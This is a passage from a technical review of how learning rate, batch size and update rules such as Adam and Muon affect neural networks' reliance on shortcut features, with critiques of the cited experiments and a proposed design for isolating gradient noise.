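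The experiments count against two other explanations of why high learning rates help. Puli and colleagues suggested that high learning rates keep the margins of majority and minority examples similar, which would also keep their losses similar. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, however, the two groups' average losses were further apart at the high learning rate. Sparse activity also seems to be a consequence rather than the cause, because some learning rates were high enough to improve accuracy but too low to make the activity sparser.

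The proposed mechanism doesn't need gradient noise. A full batch contains all the minority examples, and GD with large steps could overshoot in the same way. Barsbey and colleagues did not test this.

### Batch size and other settings

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings for ResNet-18. The table gives the range of test accuracy for each:

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
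|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 72.9–90.3% | 87.6–95.9% | 24.7–46.1% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8% | 85.0–95.9% | 25.9–40.4% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7–91.0% | 85.7–95.8% | 26.3–34.1% |

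The best accuracy from changing the batch size was within two points of the best from changing the learning rate on all three datasets. Changing the learning rate had a clearer advantage in compressibility, which the researchers tested by removing between 10% and 90% of the neurons. On Colored MNIST, networks kept up to 80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers varied the learning rate, compared with up to 66% when they varied the batch size. Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets.

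Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, so minority examples contribute more of the gradient. Its success on both digit datasets suggests that reweighting can be enough to reduce reliance on a shortcut. On MNIST-CIFAR it helped less than a high learning rate did, so reweighting may not fully explain the high learning rate's effect there.

The paper lists the batch sizes as 0.01 to 0.3333. These are evidently reciprocals, so the batches ranged from 100 examples down to three. The lowest accuracies nearly equal those for a learning rate of 0.001 in the main experiments, which suggests that the learning rate stayed at 0.001. If so, this comparison held the learning rate constant but not the number of updates. One pass through the 60,000 images of Colored MNIST takes 600 updates with batches of 100 and 20,000 with batches of three. All runs apparently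 stopped at 100% training accuracy, but networks can reach this point after different numbers of updates and with different training losses.

In an additional experiment on Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues compared learning rates after training until the loss was below 0.00001, and the results were similar to their earlier ones. This makes unequal training loss an unlikely explanation for the effect of learning rate, but they don't report the same check for batch size.

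### Other comparisons

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with more and less gradient noise. The high-noise networks were trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256, and the low-noise networks with 0.02 and 1,024. Adding a small pattern of rectangles to an image raised confidence in the label "truck" by 7% in the low-noise networks and 2% in the high-noise networks. A black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" by 14% and 9%, respectively.

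These results suggest that low noise increases reliance on simple patterns, but the learning rate and batch size changed together. The high-noise networks also had higher test accuracy (93% versus 89%), so the low-noise networks may simply have learned less about the objects.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on Waterbirds and CelebA, with batch sizes from 2 to 128. Barsbey and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the learning rate is the setting most likely to affect reliance on shortcuts. The learning rate and weight decay varied along with batch size, so the search didn't isolate the effect of batch size. Every Waterbirds run also lasted 360 passes through the data, so runs with the smallest batches made 64 times as many updates as runs with the largest.

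Li and colleagues compare GD with SGD but don't report matching the learning rate or the number of updates. So none of these experiments compares full-batch with small-batch training on a shortcut dataset at the same learning rate, number of updates and training loss.

A difference in the number of updates can account for what looks like a large effect of batch size. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) cites later work in which the accuracy gap found by Keskar and colleagues closed once large-batch training ran for as many steps as small-batch training, rather than as many passes over the data. The full-batch results of Geiping and colleagues suggest the same. However, all of these results concern ordinary test accuracy, not reliance on a shortcut.

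Experiments on rare classes have had mixed results with small batches. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) found that small batches helped a ResNet-50 when some classes were very rare, and that batch size made little difference when the classes were balanced. Its main text doesn't report matching the number of updates or the training loss. *Background Splitting* (2020) found that ordinary fine-tuning worked best with batches of 512, rather than the usual 64 or 128, when most images belonged to a background class. It also notes that smaller batches need much longer training and lower learning rates to converge, so its comparison may not isolate batch size either. A rare class also differs from a group of minority examples, because there need not be another feature that points to the wrong label.

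*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) found that mini-batch SGD shrinks the first-layer weights to zero on inputs that are irrelevant to the label, while GD needs an explicit penalty to do so. The paper proves that the effect is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The networks reached similar losses, so a better fit doesn't explain the difference. SGD may not remove shortcuts in the same way, because they do predict the training labels.

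### Chance correlations in small batches

Small batches could also encourage a network to learn false associations. Suppose half of the training images carry a watermark, half have the answer "yes", and the two are independent. On average, the watermark appears on all the "yes" images and no others in one out of 16 batches of four, but in only one out of 256 batches of eight. An update on such a batch can strengthen a link between the watermark and the answer that doesn't exist in the full data.

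In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in models that answer questions about images. They added invented user names and identification numbers to some images at random, with no relation to the answers. They then computed a model's gradient on a batch with and without this text and measured how similar the two directions were, where 100% means identical. After each measurement, they reset the model's weights.

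For Qwen-VL, a model with about seven billion weights, the average similarity increased with batch size on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 92.0% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| GQA | 91.4% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| OCR-VQA | 88.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| TextVQA | 78.4% | 81.1% | 84.6% |
| VisualGenome | 89.0% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

The private text thus changed the gradient most in the smallest batches. Ju and colleagues attribute this to chance correlations. If an answer *y* and an added text *u* are independent numbers with variances σ_y² and σ_u², their covariance in a batch of *B* examples averages zero but has variance

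$$\frac{\sigma_y^2\sigma_u^2}{B-1}.$$

This variance is 7/3 times as large for batches of four as for batches of eight. The measured change was largest for batches of one, but the formula doesn't apply to them because a correlation between two quantities can't be calculated from a single example.

Averaging is a simpler explanation. The added text changes each example's gradient in a somewhat different direction. These changes partly cancel when averaged over a larger batch, but the part of the gradient that the examples share does not. Similarity would therefore increase with batch size even if the model never linked the text to the answers.

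Gradient similarity also doesn't measure reliance on a shortcut. In a related test on COCO, the private text reduced similarity to 97.0%, and ordinary changes such as rotating or brightening the images reduced it further, to 93.8%. A changed gradient shows that the model responds to a difference in the input, but not that its answers come to depend on that difference. Chance correlations also tend to cancel over many batches, since one batch may link a name to "yes" and another to "no".

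Ju and colleagues found signs that the model retained the private text after normal fine-tuning with batches of 32. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell names in the training images from new ones with over 90% accuracy, compared with 85.5% before fine-tuning. However, the model never gave the correct identification number when asked, and its scores on a separate question-answering test changed by at most 1.1 points. They did not repeat these tests with different batch sizes, so their advice to use larger batches is based on the single-step gradients and the covariance argument.

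### How to isolate gradient noise

A decisive experiment would use a dataset like Colored MNIST with correct labels, where the core feature fits every training example and the shortcut fits most of them. Each run would start from the same random weights and take the same number of updates at the same learning rate, with no momentum, weight decay or random changes to the images. Full-batch training would need 600 passes through the data for every pass of SGD with batches of 100.

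The size of the noise could vary without any change to the batch size. At each step, the researchers would compute both the full gradient ∇L and the gradient ∇L_S on a random batch, and then update the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta_t)+s\left(\nabla L_S(\theta_t)-\nabla L(\theta_t)\right)\right].$$

Setting *s* = 0 gives GD and *s* = 1 gives SGD. With batches of 100, *s* = 2 gives noise with the same variance as batches of about 25. At any given weights, the average step is the same for every *s*. Adding Gaussian noise to GD would be a poor substitute, as it was in the experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano. Mini-batch noise is also correlated over time if each pass uses every example once, as *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) points out.

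The experiment should repeat this comparison at several learning rates. If accuracy on minority test examples rises with *s* at a fixed learning rate, noise reduces reliance on the shortcut. If accuracy rises with the learning rate even when *s* = 0, longer steps are enough to reduce that reliance without noise. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a common way to keep the noise constant, would not separate these effects because it also changes the step length. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also shows that this rule fails at high learning rates and small batch sizes.

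Runs with the same number of updates can have different training losses, so the researchers should also compare runs at the point where each first reaches a given loss. They should record the loss on majority and minority examples separately, because two networks can have the same total loss even if only one has memorised the exceptions. Measurements should begin early in training, because *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) argues that mini-batch noise has only a weak effect once the loss is near zero.

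A fair comparison also needs a rule for choosing settings that doesn't favour one method. Idrissi and colleagues found that, for ordinary training, worst-group accuracy averaged 15.6 points lower across four datasets when they chose settings without group labels in the validation data. Reporting results for every learning rate would avoid this choice.

Another set of runs could test whether the benefit of noise comes from variation in the number of minority examples per batch. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) proposes batches that each have about the same mix of common and rare examples as the full data. With 2.5% minority examples, every such batch of 40 would contain exactly one, whereas 36% of ordinary batches that size contain none. If fixing the mix removed the benefit, the benefit would come from the varying number of minority examples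 and not from differences between examples of the same kind.

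## What changes when the update rule changes

Plain GD and SGD take steps proportional to a gradient. Many networks, including most large language models, are trained with rules that rescale the gradient first, which changes the features they learn early. Rescaling also gives batch size an effect it doesn't have under SGD, because averaging the rescaled batch gradients gives a different result from rescaling the full gradient.

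### Two ways to rescale a gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for its recent gradients and *v* for their squares. The update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate η times a fraction: the running average of the weight's gradient, divided by the square root of the running average of its squared gradient. If the gradient stays about the same from step to step, this fraction is close to +1 or −1, however small the gradient is. Without the averaging, every weight moves by exactly η, and only the sign of its gradient matters. Much of the theory about Adam covers this simpler rule, called sign descent.

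Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any gradient matrix *G* is a sum of patterns, each of which links one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output. The strength of a pattern is its singular value. If *S* holds the singular values, and *U* and *V* the directions, Muon's update is

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top},\qquad\text{where}\quad G_t=USV^{\top}.$$

Leaving out *S* gives every pattern a strength of one. In practice, *G* combines recent gradients, and Muon computes *UV*ᵀ approximately. Theorists usually study a simplified Muon that uses only the current gradient and computes *UV*ᵀ exactly.

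Muon and sign descent can turn the same gradient into quite different steps. Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which is the sum of one pattern with strength 4 and another with strength 2. GD moves the weights twice as far along the first pattern as along the second. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both patterns equally. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only the stronger pattern.

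### Adam and the coloured patch

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained with Adam are less prone to simplicity bias than networks trained with SGD. They trained a two-layer network with each method to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. A small patch in the corner was red on the zeros and green on the other digits. On test images with the colours swapped, the SGD-trained network scored 66.6% and the Adam-trained one scored 86%. A network that used only the patch would score zero, so both networks made some use of the digit.

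The researchers also trained a linear model on the task and measured how often each network agreed with it on the test images. The SGD network agreed 95.5% of the time and the Adam network 84%. They took this as a sign that Adam learned a more complex rule, but it adds little to the evidence from the networks' accuracy. With two classes, whenever a network and the linear model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If both comparisons used the same linear model, its accuracy must have been between 70% and 71.1%. A network with 86% accuracy must then disagree with it on at least about 15% of images, and the Adam network disagreed on 16%.

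Their theory explains more clearly why the two rules differ. It uses points in a plane, where one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster.

In the simplest version, each cluster is a single point, and the three points are (−1.25, 0), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, −1). Suppose a neuron with tiny starting weights and a positive output weight responds to the left and upper points. The first GD step moves it along (3.25, 1), so it now responds to both points on the right. Their vertical parts cancel, so every later step is horizontal. The first sign descent step instead moves it along (1, 1), so it responds only to the upper point and keeps moving diagonally. In this version, about 30% of neurons end up slanted under sign descent or Adam,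 compared with 15% under GD.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove that, for clusters with some spread, GD turns every neuron horizontal and gives a straight boundary, while sign descent gives a bent one. The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss whose gradient never shrinks as the network becomes confident. In simulations with these clusters, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than GD's.

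They also compared worst-group accuracy on larger tasks, including MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model must decide how two sentences are related, and negation words are the shortcut.

| Data | Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined digit and photograph | ResNet-18 | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 54.4% | 67.2% |
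| Online comments | BERT | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On the comments, SGD's average accuracy was also much lower (73.0% against 83.7%), so SGD may simply have trained BERT less well. On the joined images, SGD started from a learning rate of 0.001. Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the learning rate over a range that begins at 0.001, so poor tuning could explain part of Adam's lead.

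A fairer test used the ±1 strings of Qiu and colleagues, with a search over learning rates for both SGD and Adam. At similar training losses, refitting the last layer to predict the core feature gave a correlation of 0.51 with that feature after SGD and 0.87 after Adam. For the shortcut, the correlations were 0.78 after SGD and 0.36 after Adam.

### Muon and the label-revealing pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, dispute the idea that less simplicity bias is always better when the data contain a shortcut. Their theory begins with a two-layer linear network. Let *s* be a feature's strength in the data and σ the strength the network has learned so far. With very small steps and a small start,

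$$\text{GD:}\quad\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma),\qquad\qquad\text{simplified Muon:}\quad\sigma(t)=\min(t^2,s).$$

Under gradient descent, the time needed to learn a feature of strength *s* is proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns features one after another, strongest first. Under simplified Muon, all features grow at the same rate until each reaches its full strength, so the weakest finishes first.

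Suppose one feature has strength 4 and the other 1, and GD starts both at 0.001. When the stronger feature is half learned, the network has learned these amounts of each:

| Stronger feature in the data | GD | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Core 2, shortcut 0.008 | Core 2, shortcut 1 |
| Shortcut | Core 0.008, shortcut 2 | Core 1, shortcut 2 |

GD favors the stronger feature, which excludes the shortcut in one case and the core feature in the other, so simplicity bias can help on one dataset and hurt on another. "Simple" here means that the network has learned few features, not that the rule behind each feature is simple. A single pixel is a simpler cue than the shape of a digit, but GD learns the pixel later if it is faint enough. Strength in this sense is closer to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

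In the linear theory, the weaker feature eventually catches up. But if both features predict the same label, gradient starvation can preserve the stronger feature's early lead.

To test this in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. They trained a small convolutional network with the full Muon and with SGD, using batches of 64. On images without the pixel, SGD was more accurate if the training pixel had been faint, and Muon was more accurate if it had been bright. When the digit and a pixel of the default brightness conflicted, the SGD network's predictions more often matched the digit, while the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

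A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but gave them different weight. The comparison across brightness levels used each method's best accuracy at any point in training, and someone who didn't know about the shortcut could not choose that point. The paper reports weight decay only for the Muon weights, and that decay might account for some of the difference.

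An earlier experiment in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) fits the case in which the shortcut is stronger. It used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the digit on 99% of training images, and colour again dominated their strongest components. Accuracy on minority examples improved much earlier with Muon than with two other rules, one that rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length and one that uses only its signs. In the paper's linear model, GD and simplified Muon eventually reach the same solution, so Muon's advantage there depends on stopping early.

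### When batch size changes the limit

For a linear model on separable data, batch size can change which solution Adam approaches, but not which one SGD approaches. Full-batch Adam approaches the maximum-margin solution that minimizes the largest absolute weight, while GD approaches the one that minimizes the sum of squared weights. Baek and colleagues show that Adam with a batch size of one can approach a solution different from both.

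Adam behaves differently with full batches and batches of one because of the denominator in its update. In full-batch training, Adam divides the average gradient by roughly its own size, which leaves only the sign. With batches of one, the denominator is based on an average of the squared gradients of single examples, which stays large even where those gradients cancel.

The earlier problem with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both labelled +1, shows the effect. Full-batch sign descent adds the same amount to all three weights. With batches of one and a long memory for *v*, the third weight moves √2 times as far as the others, because both examples contribute to it. Scaled so that both margins are one, the solutions are:

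| Method | First and second weights | Third weight |
|---|---|---|
| GD, or SGD with any batch size | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adam, batches of one | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Adam, full batch | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Small batches bring Adam closer to GD here and increase its reliance on the third input. That input could be a shortcut, such as a background shared by two species of waterbird, or it could be the core feature, with the other two inputs being incidental details.

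Baek and colleagues prove that the match with GD is exact when all the coordinates of each example have the same size, because the denominator is then the same for every weight. On other data, the limit depends on the dataset. Their analysis omits the tiny constant that programs add to Adam's denominator. That constant would eventually dominate the denominator as the gradients vanish, and it can change the limit.

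Adam's denominator also matters earlier in training, because it can counteract gradient starvation. In the logistic example with 10% minority examples and a separate weight for each feature, the core feature's gradient falls to 36% of its initial size once the network has learned the shortcut, and the GD step shrinks in proportion. Full-batch Adam still takes a full step of η for the core weight once its running averages have caught up. With batches of one, Adam's step is about 0.6η, because the typical gradient of a single example is larger than the average gradient. With 1% minority examples, that step is only 0.2η. Small batches therefore remove part of full-batch Adam's protection against gradient starvation.

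Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, find a similar difference for a family of rules that includes sign descent and Muon. They can guarantee that training without momentum classifies every separable dataset correctly only if it uses full batches. Their counterexample has two training points, (1, −ε) from one class and (ε, −1) from the other, where ε is between 0 and 1. The inputs have the same signs but different labels, so with batches of one their sign updates are opposites. The model can't classify both points correctly, whichever has had more influence. A full-batch step averages the gradients before taking signs, and it classifies both correctly.

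Momentum helps by averaging gradients over several batches before the rescaling. Let γ be the largest possible margin, β the momentum, *k* the number of batches in each pass and *R* a limit on the size of the inputs. The guaranteed margin is then

$$\gamma-2(1-\beta)\,k(k^2-1)R,$$

provided this is positive. It approaches the full-batch value as β approaches one or as the batches get larger. The guarantee is cautious. With ten batches per pass it requires β to be above roughly 0.999, but in a simulation with ten batches, 0.99 was enough to come close to the full-batch solution.

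Variance reduction restores the full-batch limit exactly, for any batch size. At the start of each pass it saves a copy of the weights, W̃, and computes the full gradient there. It then replaces each batch gradient by

$$\nabla L_S(W)-\nabla L_S(\tilde W)+\nabla L(\tilde W),$$

where *S* is the batch. The noise in the first two terms largely cancels when the weights have moved little. The guaranteed convergence is slower, however. Li, Tang and Zou also construct a dataset on which batches of one, with neither remedy, lead to a limit that depends on how common each class is and not on the size of the inputs.

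### Noise and the order of learning

Small batches can also make Muon learn strong features faster than weak ones, which it otherwise doesn't do. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) explains this through the average sign of a noisy gradient. Suppose two features have gradients of 0.4 and 0.1. Without noise, both have sign +1 and grow equally fast. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the average signs are about 0.31 and 0.08, so the stronger feature grows almost four times as fast as the weaker one, much as it would under GD.

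This would also explain why Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues' Adam network learned a less bent boundary with batches of 50 than with full batches. For these rules, noise may strengthen a shortcut that is stronger than the core feature, whereas Li, Gai and Zhang's game model predicts the opposite for SGD. However, Jacobs and Burkholz assume noise of equal size in every direction, which real mini-batches don't produce.

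The experiments measured effective rank, roughly the number of patterns a weight matrix uses. An image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon had lower effective rank when batches were smaller. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate rose in proportion. These results fit the theory, but the effect in the language model is small, and a lower rank could come from dropping either feature.

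### Evidence from larger models

The largest models in these shortcut tests are BERT and ResNet-50, and both tests compared Adam with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale. They trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD model could also continue sequences with steps of −2, but the Muon model could not. However, the SGD model lost this ability when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, normalised the layers or added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have. The result therefore provides little evidence about large language models.

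Studies of larger language models mostly compare Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, and measure what a model learns and forgets in fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) covers nearly 600 pretraining runs on models with 30 to 600 million weights. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares the two when the same optimizer is used for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Muon gave a better balance of learning and forgetting on general instructions, and roughly the same on mathematics and code.

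The evidence on changing the update rule between pretraining and fine-tuning is mixed. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, report that switching from Adam to Muon made results worse, which they relate to the rules' different implicit biases. Restricting the size of the updates reduced the harm. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that switching did little harm, and Muon remained competitive for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained open models with up to 14 billion weights.

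*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises findings that, on text where a few classes are common and most are rare, Muon learned the rare classes better than Adam and matched it on the common ones. This agrees with the theory that Muon gives weak patterns more weight. But a weak pattern in ordinary text may be a rare fact worth learning or an accidental cue like the faint pixel, and accuracy on rare classes doesn't show which of these Muon learned.
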